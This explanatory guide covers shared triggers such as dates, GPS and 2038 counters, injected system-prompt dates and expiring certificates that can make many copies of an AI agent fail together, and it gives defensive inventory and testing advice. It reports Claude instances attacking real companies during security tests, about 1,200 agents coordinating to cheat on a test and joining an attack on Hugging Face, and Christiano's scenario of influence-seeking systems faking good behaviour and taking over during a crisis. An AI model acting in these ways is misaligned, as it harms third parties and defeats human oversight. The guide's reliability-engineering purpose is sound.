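# Dates, World Events and Shared Inputs as Simultaneous Triggers for Many AI Instances

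## What a shared trigger is and why many copies can respond together

A shared trigger is an event or input that reaches many running copies of one AI model within a short time and sets off the same hidden fault in each of them. It might be a date, a power cut, a piece of news or a web page that thousands of copies read. Training a large model costs far more than running it, so a developer trains one model and customers run many copies of it on unrelated jobs. Every copy has any fault that the developer's tests missed. Many of those copies work as agents, which means that the software around the model lets it run code, send email and delete files as well as write.

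Ordinary software can fail in the same way. On 29 February 2024, self-service fuel pumps around New Zealand stopped working. Craymer (2024) reported for Reuters, in *'Leap year glitch' shuts some New Zealand fuel pumps*, that four fuel companies had pumps out of action. The head of Invenco, which supplied the payment software, blamed a "leap year glitch". Staffed stations could still take payment, according to Bloomberg (2024).

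Each pump's copy of the payment software is like an instance, which is one running copy of a model with its own context (the text it is working from), tools and task. The pumps together are like a fleet, which is all the instances of one model or agent product in service at the same time. The code that mishandled the extra day was a latent flaw. In an AI system, a latent flaw is a fault in the model or its surrounding software that has no visible effect until some condition holds. A trigger is the condition or input that makes the flaw take effect, in this case the date. The date was a shared trigger because it reached every pump directly, without passing from one pump to the next.

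### Four conditions for simultaneous harm

Many instances can do damage at the same moment only if four things are true:

1. The copies share a flaw.
2. The stimulus reaches them.
3. It arrives at all of them within a short time.
4. They have the authority to do damage.

The New Zealand pumps met all four, though they barely met the last, since about the worst a failed pump can do is refuse a sale. An agent with the password to a company's servers can do much more harm. Whatever the flaw is, an agent's authority limits the harm it can do. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that an agent without write access cannot delete protected data.

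Instances of one model share its flaws because they have identical weights, the numbers that training produces and that govern how the model responds. But their instructions, memory and tools differ, and there is usually some randomness in what a model writes. The AI company Anthropic saw the effect of this variation when it investigated cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. One research model stopped its attack after it identified the target as real. When Anthropic restarted the same model from points in the record of that run, it continued the attack in most of the reruns. A shared flaw may therefore appear in only some instances, so a trigger is better understood as raising the chance of failure across the whole fleet at once.

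Different models can also share a flaw. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) gave 38 language models ten sets of test questions. For each of the 703 possible pairs, they counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer, then corrected for chance, so that a score of zero means no more overlap than chance would produce. They also measured how similar the models were by checking how well a program could compress their free-form writing together. The average score was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar, about half as much but still above zero. An operator who adds a different model as a backup may therefore get some protection, but less than if the two models failed independently. The study used exam-style questions, and nobody knows how closely its figures would apply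 to models responding to the same emergency.

Whether a stimulus reaches an instance depends on the instance's inputs. A date reaches any instance that has a clock or a date in its instructions, while a news story reaches only those that read the news or interact with people who have read it.

If a flaw shows up in one instance in March and in another in June, engineers have three months to find it, but if it shows up in every instance within the same ten minutes, they have no useful warning. A calendar date does not arrive everywhere at once. New Zealand is among the first countries to enter each new day, as Craymer noted, so a leap-day fault that follows local time would appear there while most of the world was still on 28 February. (Invenco said that its fault was confined to the New Zealand code.) In a fleet that runs on a single universal clock, all the instances reach the new date together,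 so none of them can give early warning to the rest.

### Why separate faults average out

Insurers need to distinguish separate faults from faults that share a cause. Suppose one company insures a thousand houses in a thousand towns against kitchen fires. One household's carelessness doesn't affect another's, so the number of claims changes little from year to year, and the company can set aside roughly the right amount of money. Suppose another company insures a thousand houses in one valley against flood. Most years it gets no claims, and one year it gets a thousand. The two companies might have the same average yearly loss, but only the first can plan around it.

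Speaking about AI, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told Reinsurance News that traditional insurance depends on "uncorrelated, diversifiable risk pools". In Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, he estimates that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's misfiring agent, but not a thousand losses at once from a single upstream failure.

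The same holds for a fleet of AI instances. When their faults are unrelated, only a few instances are failing at any given hour, the rest keep working, and the staff on duty can deal with the failures. Having one instance check another's work also helps, because the two are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. When the faults have a common cause, there is no healthy majority to keep working, the staff have a thousand problems instead of three, and the checker has the fault too. How much more likely a mass failure becomes depends on how strongly the common cause links the instances' failures.

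*Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) gives an invented but realistic example. Three monitoring agents built on one model family watch a computer network. When a connection briefly times out, all three mistake it for a hardware failure and trigger an unnecessary switch to backup equipment. An operator who saw all three agree would probably trust them, though their agreement is little better evidence than one agent's opinion.

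*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) treats it as "no longer a conjecture" that agents with the same base model may fail together. It describes a study in which three cooperating programs made joint errors 3.53 times as often as independent programs would have, and 57.2% of the errors came when the programs agreed. The programs were conventional statistical learners of three different kinds, not language models, and they classified network intrusions and hospital readmissions. The study is good evidence that agreement can mislead, but it did not vary whether the programs shared a model, so it does not measure how much more often programs fail together when they do.

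### Acting together without contact

Agents can also do harm in numbers because they are in contact with one another. They may coordinate on purpose, by exchanging messages and dividing up the work. Bad behavior may also spread, as when one agent writes a harmful instruction into a file and the next agent reads it and obeys. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes one such case, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents used a message board to help each other cheat on a test and 700 joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

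A shared trigger doesn't require messages between instances or spread from one to another, and no instance has to know that the others exist. An operator who cuts every link between agents therefore blocks messages and spread, but the agents can still all respond to the same date.

One of the incidents Anthropic assessed in September 2026 comes close to showing identical copies separately taking the same harmful action. Its model Claude Opus 4.7 was working on a security exercise with a fictional target. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and a real company happened to share the fictional target's name. Four separate runs attacked the real company. The model recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Anthropic found no coordination between agents in any of the incidents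 and no goals beyond the assigned task. When its researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

There were only four runs, and they shared a faulty test setup, whereas a shared trigger in the wider world would be an outside event. Timing also did not affect the result. Still, a real model behaved this way. Given the same input several times, it did the same damage because of the same flaw.

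Common cause and contact can also work in sequence. A storm might directly cause a few hundred agents to make mistakes, and those mistakes might then become bad inputs for thousands more.

### Christiano's "correlated automation failure"

A sequence of that kind is central to *What failure looks like*, a 2019 post on the forum LessWrong by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to try to do what people intend.) Training tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps the ones that score well. Christiano argues that a system that seeks influence would score well, because doing the job properly is a good way to gain influence. Testing for good behavior doesn't easily weed out such a system, since it would also have reason to look good in tests. Christiano thought it "very plausible" that training would produce such systems by default, but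 did not claim to know how often.

As long as people can correct or switch off a system that misbehaves, influence-seeking systems do best by being useful and looking harmless. People will deal with scattered failures, such as an automated company that disappears with the money. But society relies more on automation each year, and eventually, Christiano wrote, "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure". From then on, influence-seeking systems have more to gain from ending up in control after a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate.

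Christiano expected an unrecoverable failure to come during a crisis, such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Recovery would first become impossible then, and the crisis would also supply the shocks that set off the first failures. In his scenario, a few automated systems go wrong in response to a local shock. Their failures enlarge the disturbance and push more systems into distribution shift, where the inputs they receive, or the right responses to them, no longer match those in training and testing. Those systems fail too, and frightened people make mistakes of their own.

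This story contains two separate ideas. The first is that systems fail because the world no longer resembles their training data. This requires no motive, and the fuel pumps are an example. The second is that systems stop cooperating because they can see that nobody is able to stop them. Christiano's catastrophe depends on this second idea, which does require a motive. He wrote that his scenario differs from an ordinary accident because it leaves people with powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably cannot get rid of.

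An agent with no interest in influence can still do serious harm in a crisis if it is reckless, which Anthropic describes as a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. For example, during a power cut, a thousand instances, each told to keep one customer's website running, could each grab whatever spare server capacity they find. Together they could use up the capacity a hospital was counting on, even though none of them sought influence or knew about the others. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023), an audience member suggested that it would also be dangerous if every simple industrial controller failed at once. Christiano more or less agreed, replying that if all the cars failed, that might be enough to kill everyone. He did not consider this an especially striking claim, unlike the claim that AI systems might want to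 take over.

That claim drew the sharpest questions in the comments on Christiano's 2019 post. Richard Ngo doubted that influence-seeking systems would all turn against humans at once. He argued that the most influential systems have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police each other. He compared this to every national leader launching a coup on the same day. The world might already be unable to recover from that, but it is unlikely to happen unless the leaders have a strong way to coordinate and hold each other to the plan.

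Wei Dai disagreed about the coordination, noting that in China's warlord era many military commanders became warlords at around the same time without especially strong agreement among them. Wei Dai argued that today's leaders hold back because most of them would gain nothing from a coup. Ngo replied that the issue was whether enough systems could coordinate while others opposed them. This seemed difficult if each had about as much power as a company, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Pressed on whether that point would come sooner or later, Ngo answered "Probably", with considerable uncertainty, mostly about whether things would go wrong in this particular way.

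In the 2023 talk, Christiano came partway toward Ngo's position. He accepted that a takeover attempt makes sense for one system only if the others will join in, and compared the situation to a revolt or a coup. Most of the time each system behaves because the others would crush it if it acted alone. A shock such as a war can change this by making it harder for people to notice trouble and step in. Every system can see that the moment has come, so the shock partly replaces the messages they would otherwise need to send each other. But this scenario requires much more than the power cut did, because each system has to want influence and correctly guess what the others will do. Christiano put the probability of outcomes of this sort at "tens of percent", well short of very likely.

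Another reader, niplav, reviewed the 2019 post and was "a bit more skeptical" of this half of it, because a collective turn would require fairly high levels of coordination between agents of differing intelligence, some of which would be tempted to act too early. Niplav still thought it held up pretty well, in part because AI systems might turn out to be good at cooperating. Ngo later found the cascade too vague to rule anything out and lowered the probability of the whole scenario. The description leaves open what exactly the failing systems are doing, whether they would have to control armies to make the damage permanent or only basic infrastructure, and how well they must cooperate to keep people from dealing with them one at a time.

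The first two questions are just as hard to answer for anyone worried about reckless agents. The third is easier because Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight in the incidents it examined, and people who notice a problem in time can switch off agents that do not resist.

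## List every input that reaches all the copies

Engineers can't test how a fleet responds to an input they haven't noticed, so the work starts with a list of everything the copies receive in common. An engineer can take one copy doing an ordinary job, save all the text it received, and note who or what wrote each part. If the same source also supplies other copies, that part goes on the list. The customer's message can be left off because only this copy saw it.

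Most inventories will include the date, the system prompts, updates to the model and its software, scheduled tasks and retrieved web pages. A system prompt is text that comes before the user's messages. The operator writes one, and the provider (the company that supplies the model) may add its own. Some agents also share a memory, where one copy saves notes that others read later. The state of the physical world belongs on the list too, since a power cut can reach the copies through failed orders and messages from worried customers, even if no copy reads the news.

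Instruction files are easy to miss. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* recommends that developers audit every file the model can read, including "skills" (instructions for particular kinds of task) and AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents. OpenAI recommends this because GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in such files. If a thousand agents load the same file, one careless line affects all of them.

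### Four things to record

For each input, the engineer records who can change it, how close together in time the copies receive it, whether a copy can ignore it, and whether the company can simulate it in advance.

Anyone who can change an input can set off a trigger, by mistake or on purpose, and can often remove it. An operator can correct its own prompt in minutes but has to wait for the provider to correct the provider's. The forum post *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, by dmarkin, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave June 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The model cited its system prompt and would not confirm later facts. OpenAI's documentation listed the cutoff as 31 August 2025. Another forum member reproduced the error, which suggests that one wrong line from the provider was reaching separate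 customers, none of whom could edit it.

A system prompt is in a copy's context from the start, whereas a web page usually gets there only if the copy looks for it. With Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude decides when to search. It tends to search for news and current prices and to answer from memory on settled facts. A big news event could therefore both change web pages and prompt more copies to read them. The operator can cap the number of searches and allow or block particular sites.

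An input is easy to simulate if the operator controls it. A tester can put a different date in the operator's prompt, serve the agent a fake web page or make a payment tool return an error. Text that the provider adds is harder to test, because the operator may not know the wording or may be unable to change it.

### How closely together inputs arrive

Computers around the world share a standard clock, Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), whose date changes everywhere at once. Local dates take 26 hours to change. A new day starts first in Kiribati's Line Islands, 14 hours ahead of UTC, at 10:00 UTC on the previous day. It starts last in the time zone 12 hours behind UTC, which contains only uninhabited islands and ships, at 12:00 UTC on the day itself. An operator whose agents use local dates may therefore get hours of warning from those furthest east, but agents that use UTC dates all reach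 a new date together.

A copy may also keep an old date after the date changes. In *Claude is blind to time. Here's the fix Anthropic didn't ship*, Edward Kubiak writes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, receives the date only once, when a session starts. A session that began at ten to midnight would still have the old date the next morning. This spreads out the arrival of the new date, but copies working side by side may have different dates.

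Scheduled tasks bunch together because people tend to choose round times. If a thousand agents start a job at 09:00, they can all read the same file within seconds of each other. Agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, fetched instructions from its site on a schedule.

Prompt changes can reach every new conversation as soon as the provider releases them. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". Willison's *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* collects the explanations. xAI blamed wording in the system prompt, including a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The programmer Ian Bicking objected that a small prompt change could not push other models that far. Both could be right if the prompt triggered a flaw the model already had. Soon afterwards, when users asked Grok 4 for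 its surname, it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme, so the first failure became an input to the next.

A model can also become unavailable. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Any operator whose fleet ran on one of those models had to stop work or switch to another model with different flaws.

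### The date that OpenAI adds

A language model has no clock. It gets the date from software that writes it into the model's context or from a tool that returns it. Training may also affect which date the model treats as current, but an inventory only needs to record who supplies the date.

Developers may not know that someone else is giving the model the date. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to reach the model. He had not supplied the date, but the model correctly answered 15 August 2025. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the same date in French, so his prompt had not replaced whatever text contained the date. Another user got the model to reproduce what seemed to be that text, with the date at the top. Willison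 could not confirm the wording and asked OpenAI to document the text.

OpenAI had earlier made a smaller addition, a sentence about the knowledge cutoff for GPT-4o mini. An employee confirmed this in the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, explaining that without the sentence the model made more mistakes about the previous year's events. The employee admitted that failing to document the addition was "definitely a miss".

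An added date causes trouble when it conflicts with the date a developer sets. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* describes a developer's February 2026 test of an agent that chose dates for appointments. The test used search results saved on one day, so the agent needed to believe it was still that day. The developer told four models to behave as though it were 6 February, when the real date was 12 February. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and two of Google's Gemini models answered 6 February. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini answered 12 February and explained that the system message outranked the developer's instruction. One reported answer per model is too few to show how often this happens, but the test shows that one fleet may follow a date that another ignores.

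The test used a version of GPT-5 mini from August 2025, which still received the correct date in February 2026. An operator who stays on one version of a model keeps the same weights, but the text the provider adds can change every day.

A second developer found a more serious conflict in August 2026 and described it in *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*. It was about 10:40 on a Thursday evening in Bogotá, but already Friday in UTC. Given the local date, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered that it was Thursday. When the developer attached OpenAI's web search tool and asked again, the model answered Friday, although it had not run a search. The input had grown from 61 tokens (pieces of words) to 4,497. When the developer asked about other dates in its context, the model quoted a sentence that the developer had not written, which gave Friday's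 date.

The developer tried declaring the local date authoritative, repeating that date after the user's question, and giving the tool the user's time zone, but the model still answered Friday. In the developer's live product, the same error had put the next day's date into plan titles and reminder confirmations.

This shared trigger fires every day. At midnight UTC, which is seven in the evening in Bogotá, every copy with this setup that serves customers there starts using the next day's date, and the error lasts until local midnight. A tester who goes home at six would never see it. In Tokyo, copies would use the previous day's date from midnight until nine in the morning. The evidence is one developer's report, but it includes the exact steps, so any operator can repeat the test.

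The consequences depend on the agent's instructions. AudioCodes' *Time and date variables* shows operators of its agent platform how to insert the local day into a prompt. Its example is an agent that tells customers the shop is closed at weekends. If an agent in California had that instruction but used the UTC date, it would start telling customers the shop was closed at 4 p.m. on Fridays in winter.

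The added date may also affect speed and cost. Providers store the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuse them when the next request begins with the same text. In the August 2025 forum thread *TO OPENAI*, a developer pointed out that a date near the top of the prompt would make everyone's stored results unusable at midnight UTC. Nobody in the thread measured the effect. An operator can check for it by comparing response times and bills just before and after midnight UTC.

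### What providers now document

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5*, the model already has the current date in UTC, so developers should remove the date from their own prompts unless they need a local or business one. The guide does not offer a way to turn the added date off. OpenAI's advice on GPT-6 does not mention the date, so an operator who moves to that model should check whether the date is still added. OpenAI's format for gpt-oss, a model that others can run on their own computers, includes a line for the current date, and whoever runs the model has to keep that line correct.

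Google leaves more to the developer. Users in the forum thread *Does the Gemini API natively know the current date* reported that the API does not supply the date. AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its models, may behave differently. Ai_Dev found in *Model awareness of 'environmental' data* that Gemini 3 knew the date and time there, and a forum reply did not explain why. A test in AI Studio may therefore miss a fault that appears through the API.

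For one Gemini model, Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends an instruction that includes the sentence "Remember it is 2026 this year." On 1 January 2027, that sentence will be false in every prompt that still contains it. Developers who copied this advice could then have the same fault on the same day, even if they have never met.

Claude's apps use a system prompt that Anthropic updates from time to time. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation listed the current date among the information the prompt supplied. The current version of *System prompts* mentions up-to-date information about models and products, and notes that the updates do not apply to the API. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, which some chats use when web search is off. Other chats use unpublished versions, so an inventory of inputs to a fleet running in the apps will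 be incomplete.

Documentation can be incomplete or out of date, so it helps to test the exact setup that customers use. A tester can ask for the date without supplying one, then supply a false one and ask again. The tester should repeat both tests with each tool attached, at an hour when the local date and the UTC date differ.

### An example with 10,000 agents

Suppose an online shop runs 10,000 customer-service agents on one provider's model, with 2,000 serving Japan, 5,000 serving Germany and 3,000 serving California. The agents can issue refunds. The provider adds the UTC date, and the shop's own prompt gives the local date. The shop's inventory might look like this:

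| Input | Who can change it | How closely together it arrives | Can a copy ignore it? | Can the shop simulate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTC date | Provider | All 10,000 at midnight UTC | Depends on the model and tools | Not reliably |
| Local date | Shop | Over 17 hours | Sometimes, if it conflicts with the UTC date | Yes |
| Shop's prompt | Shop | Next conversation after an edit | Rarely | Yes |
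| Provider's prompt | Provider | Unknown | Rarely | Only if the text is public |
| Model version | Provider and shop | All at once, unless the shop staggers it | No | Yes, with early access |
| Nightly refund check | Shop | Within seconds of 02:00 UTC | No | Yes |
| Shared notes on known problems | Any agent | Over hours, as agents read them | Yes, unless told to read them | Yes |
| Courier's delivery page | Courier | Within minutes if parcels are late | Yes, by not opening it | Yes, with a fake page |
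| Power cut at the warehouse | Nobody at the shop | Within minutes, through failed orders | No, if its tools fail | Partly, with fake errors |

Suppose the shop's prompt also contains the sentence about 2026. The new year starts for the Japanese agents at 15:00 UTC on 31 December, for the German agents eight hours later and for the Californian agents nine hours after that. If the Japanese agents start refusing valid refunds because they have the wrong year, the staff have eight hours to correct the prompt before another 5,000 agents can make the same mistake. If the shop had used UTC dates, the new year would have started for all 10,000 agents at the same moment, at one in the morning in Germany.

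Any agent can change the shared notes. An agent that wrongly decides the refund system is broken could save that as a fact, and thousands of others could act on it by morning. In that case, the error spreads from one copy to others, but if the shop writes the same false note and every agent loads it at 02:00, the note is a shared trigger. The inventory should therefore record who wrote each note as well as who read it.

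## Check the date and counter arithmetic in the surrounding software

Most of the inputs on such a list pass through ordinary software before they reach the model. That software stores dates, adds to them and compares them with deadlines. If it makes an arithmetic error, every copy of the model that depends on it can get the wrong answer at the same moment, however good the model is. These faults are easier to find than faults in a model's weights. An engineer who knows how a program stores the date can work out, years ahead, when it will fail and which date it will jump to.

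### Two-digit years

For decades programmers saved storage by writing years with two digits, such as "97" for 1997. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide from the US Congress's audit office, explains that this made 2000 look the same as 1900. A program that calculated ages by subtraction would have given someone born in 1960 an age of 37 in 1997 (97 − 60) and −60 in 2000 (00 − 60). GAO warned that a student-loan system could show an unpaid loan as paid.

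The thorough repair for this "Y2K" problem was to store all four digits of the year. A cheaper one, windowing, kept two digits and added a rule for reading them. With a "pivot year" of 50, a program reads 50 to 99 as 1950 to 1999, and 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049. It misreads any date outside that window. For example, a 25-year mortgage signed in 2025 ends in 2050, which the program stores as "50" and reads as 1950.

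*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, predicted trouble as pivot years approached and between programs with different pivots. If one program's pivot is 50 and another's is 30, the first reads "40" as 2040 and the second reads it as 1940. Each program can pass its own tests, and the error appears only when an agent copies a date from one to the other. Python, which many agents use to write code, still has a pivot in its standard date parser, which reads "68" as 2068 and "69" as 1969.

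Some programs use certain dates as special codes. Microsoft told Y2K testers to check 9 September 1999 because some programs used a row of nines this way. Programmers today often write 31 December 9999 to mean "never", and a program with a smaller date range may raise an error or convert it to a date in the past.

### Leap days

A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year, but 2100 will not be. Programmers sometimes get this rule wrong, but a more common mistake is to calculate "a year from today" by adding one to the year without changing the day or month. On 29 February 2028, that gives 29 February 2029, which doesn't exist. Depending on the software, the result may be an error, a refusal or a silent change to 1 March.

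Fuel pumps in New Zealand failed on a leap day, and Microsoft (2012) linked an outage of its Azure cloud service to a time calculation that was wrong for the leap year. Such a fault may take effect on only one day in 1,461, so a team that tests its software every working day for three years can miss it. A tester should also try 31 December 2028, the 366th day of that year, because a program with a 365-row table has no row for it.

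### The GPS week counter

GPS satellites broadcast the time, and phone networks, power grids and financial systems set their clocks by it. The original signal gives the date as a week number and the number of seconds since that week began. The week number has 10 bits, so it counts from 0 to 1,023 and then returns to 0.

The count started in January 1980 and has returned to zero twice. A US Navy table shows that the satellites broadcast week 0 for the week of 22 August 1999 and again for the week of 7 April 2019. The US government's page *GPS Week Number Rollover* gives 20 November 2038 as the next date. The receiver has to work out which week 0 is meant, and if it gets this wrong, its date can go back almost 20 years.

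The second rollover came at 23:59:42 UTC on 6 April 2019, which was 8 p.m. in New York. The city ran a private wireless network, NYCWiN, for its police, fire and other departments. Its radio sites needed matching clocks to work together, and they took the time from GPS receivers. Gartner's *NYCWiN Incident Assessment* (2019), a review for the city, found that those receivers had outdated firmware. After the rollover, the control room began receiving alerts that sites had lost GPS. The sites kept running on stored time, but as that expired, they went down one by one during the night. The city did not have the full network back until 17 April.

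The trigger reached all the receivers at the same time, but the failures were spread over hours. Someone watching only the failures could have mistaken them for separate faults. A fleet of agents could fail in the same staggered way if each copy's stored login or timetable expires at a different time.

The city could have prevented the outage. New firmware was already on sale, but the contractor, Northrop Grumman, would have had to visit every site to install it. Nobody told the city about this option in advance. The Department of Homeland Security had warned equipment owners a year earlier. According to Pulse Uganda's *A bug crashed city's wireless network*, officials in several other departments knew about the rollover, but the department responsible for the network said it did not. The city was also planning to retire the network, NYCWiN, and Gartner noted that technology near the end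 of its life gets less attention.

The harm was modest. Inside GNSS's *GPS Rollover Hamstrings New York City Wireless Network* (2019) reported that officials lost contact with the traffic lights at 12,389 intersections. They would have known a light had failed only if someone reported it. The mayor said the outage had no serious impact, according to the Associated Press (2019).

Airlines delayed or cancelled more than a dozen flights on Boeing 777 and 787 aircraft because nobody had updated the navigation equipment properly. Australia's weather bureau grounded its balloons for a day or more. According to a report quoted in the mailing-list thread *GPS Week Number Rollover Apr 6/7*, 19 American coastal weather stations were also out of service until workers could reach them. Inside GNSS judged the rollover relatively trouble free, given the millions of receivers in the world.

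### Why a built-in reference date only delays the failure

Some manufacturers deal with the rollover by writing a reference date into the firmware, which the receiver treats as the earliest possible date. Suppose the reference is the week of 22 March 2009, when the satellites were broadcasting week 500. The receiver reads 500 to 1,023 as the weeks from March 2009 to April 2019, and 0 to 499 as the weeks that follow, so it handles the rollover on 6 April 2019 correctly. But on 5 November 2028 the satellites will broadcast 500 again, and the receiver will interpret it as March 2009.

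The Department of Homeland Security's *Upcoming Global Positioning System Week Number Rollover Event* warned owners about this. A receiver of this kind fails 1,024 weeks after its own reference date, which may be the day the manufacturer created the firmware. Anyone could look up 6 April 2019, but the receiver's owner may not know that 5 November 2028 matters. Different models will fail on different days, so fewer receivers will fail at once worldwide. But an operator with a thousand receivers of one model will still lose them all together, on a day when no government agency is issuing warnings.

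A computer's own software can cause a similar jump. In 2021 the GPS page warned that on 24 October, older versions of two programs that set computer clocks could move the date back to March 2002. GPS itself had no problem that day. Counting back 1,024 weeks from 24 October 2021 gives 10 March 2002.

Newer GPS signals have a 13-bit week number, which counts 8,192 weeks and resets in 2137. A receiver's owner therefore needs to ask the manufacturer which signal it uses and, if it uses the older one, what reference date the firmware contains.

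### Clocks that run out in 2036 and 2038

Many programs store the time as Unix time, the number of seconds since the start of 1 January 1970 in UTC. Older software keeps this count in a signed 32-bit integer, whose largest value is 2<sup>31</sup> − 1, or 2,147,483,647. The count reaches that value at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. A second later it wraps around to −2,147,483,648, which represents 20:45:52 UTC on 13 December 1901.

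A program that measures how long a job took could then get minus 136 years, and one waiting for 03:15 could wait 136 years. hack.lu's *2038 is gonna be epoch!* (2025) describes a talk by Trey Darley and Pedro Umbelino, the security researchers who founded the volunteer Epochalypse Project, on tests of real devices. They expect the logic of running programs to break down in most affected systems as time appears to reverse.

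Storing the seconds in 64 bits postpones the limit by about 292 billion years, but Umbelino (2026) warns in *Forward to the Past* that a 64-bit computer can still have the fault if it runs an old 32-bit program or uses an old data format. The fault can also be in a database, a file system or a network protocol. It can appear before 2038, for example when a program calculates the end date of a 12-year loan made today and needs a number above the limit. Some software uses all 32 bits for the number, with no sign, and so lasts until 7 February 2106, as Inglis (2019) pointed out in the GPS mailing-list thread.

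An earlier limit affects the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which computers use to set their clocks over a network. NTP counts seconds from the start of 1900 in an unsigned 32-bit number, so the count returns to zero after 2<sup>32</sup> seconds (about 136 years), on 7 February 2036. SecurityWeek's *The Y2K38 Bug Is a Vulnerability, Not Just a Date Problem* notes that the problem affects older versions of NTP. A computer that stores time correctly in 64 bits could still get a wrong date from an old time server.

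Nobody knows how many machines have these faults. Umbelino works for Bitsight, which sells security services and so has something to gain from concern about 2038. Bitsight examined about 1.5 million time servers reachable over the internet. Roughly 200,000 gave enough detail to assess, and almost 60% of those (around 120,000, or 8% of the original sample) ran on 32-bit operating systems. A 32-bit system suggests a fault but doesn't prove one, because Linux versions from 2020 onward can handle dates past the 2038 limit on 32-bit machines.

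Bitsight also found about 500,000 devices running Boa, a small web server that has been unmaintained since 2005 and almost always runs on 32-bit systems. The scan could not reach offline machines, which may be more numerous. The results are good reason to think the fault is widespread, but they don't show how many of the devices it found would do anything worse than display the wrong date.

### Certificates that expire together

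A program uses a certificate to check that it has connected to the right server. Every certificate has an end date, after which programs normally refuse the connection. When this happens, the software is working as designed and its arithmetic is correct. The connection fails because nobody replaced the certificate in time.

In 2013, Azure Storage, which holds data for other companies' software, used the same three certificates in every region, one for each of its main types of storage. They expired on 22 February at 12:29:53, 12:31:22 and 12:32:52 p.m. Pacific time, so within three minutes secure connections were failing in all regions. InfoQ (2013) reported that Team Foundation Service, a Microsoft product that depended on the storage, was down for nine hours.

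According to Microsoft, this happened even though the storage team had renewed the certificates. An internal system starts sending warnings 180 days before a certificate expires. On 7 January the team put new certificates into that system's database and into a future software release. But the team did not mark the release as containing certificates, so other releases went ahead of it. The warnings stopped because the database had the new certificates, but the servers were still using the old ones.

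Engineers detected the failure at 12:44 p.m. and soon found the cause, but it took them until 6:22 p.m. to develop and test a fix. Azure's control software complicated the work because it was designed to return each server to its earlier settings. Most customers had secure connections again by 10:45 p.m.

Microsoft then decided to monitor the certificates on its live servers as well as those in the database. It also planned to look for ways to use certificates with different end dates in different regions. An operator of AI agents can do both. A small program can connect to each tool the way an agent does and record the end date of the certificate it receives. The operator can then renew any that are close to expiring and stagger the end dates of the rest, so that one missed renewal doesn't cut off the whole fleet.

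### A false time signal can bring the date forward

A computer sets its clock from a time source it is configured to trust. If that source supplies a date in 2038, a computer with the 2038 fault can fail today. According to the hack.lu abstract, a capable attacker can therefore trigger the fault on any day they like. Umbelino reports that in Bitsight's laboratory, false NTP and GPS time crashed systems, corrupted logs and locked users out of devices.

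INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55067* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, describes a fault of this kind in the TLS4B, a commercial device that monitors fuel tanks. When the device's clock passes the 2038 limit, it goes back to 1901. Administrators can lose access, timers fail, the logs contain false entries, and the fault interferes with leak detection. An attacker who can change the device's time can trigger the fault early. The entry rates the flaw's severity as high, at 7.1 out of 10. Arawa's *CVE-2025-55067* (2025) lists no known attacks using the flaw and classes it as not automatable, which makes a sudden attack on thousands of these devices less likely.

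A shared time source can give every copy in a fleet a false date at once. Fixing the 2038 fault doesn't remove this risk, because a false date can do harm even in software with no arithmetic errors. If the clock jumps forward, logins expire and a month of scheduled jobs may fall due together. If it jumps back, a permission that should have ended at noon may stay open for years. Servers should compare several independent time sources, and a sudden jump should raise an alarm before any agent acts on the new date.

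### Where an agent product contains this code

An agent product handles dates in many places outside the model:

| Part of the product | What it does with dates | What a wrong date could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt builder | Puts the date into the model's context | Give every copy the wrong day |
| Scheduler | Decides when jobs are due | Run no jobs, or run them all at once |
| Logins and permissions | Compare an end time with the clock | Lock agents out, or leave access open |
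| Tool connections | Check certificates | Cut agents off from their tools |
| Memory | Records when notes changed | Make an old note look like the newest |
| Stored web pages | Discards a page after a set time | Keep agents working from old information |
| Logs and monitors | Put events in order and time them | Hide a stalled agent from the staff |
| Code written by the agent | Whatever the task requires | Add new date faults after testing |

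Claude Code gives the model dates in at least two places. Anthropic added a last-modified time to its memory files to help the model judge which notes are out of date. *Compare Versions*, a copy of the product's release notes, lists a fix for background sessions that did not give the model the correct date after the computer had been asleep. It is therefore worth testing a laptop that is closed on Friday and opened on Monday.

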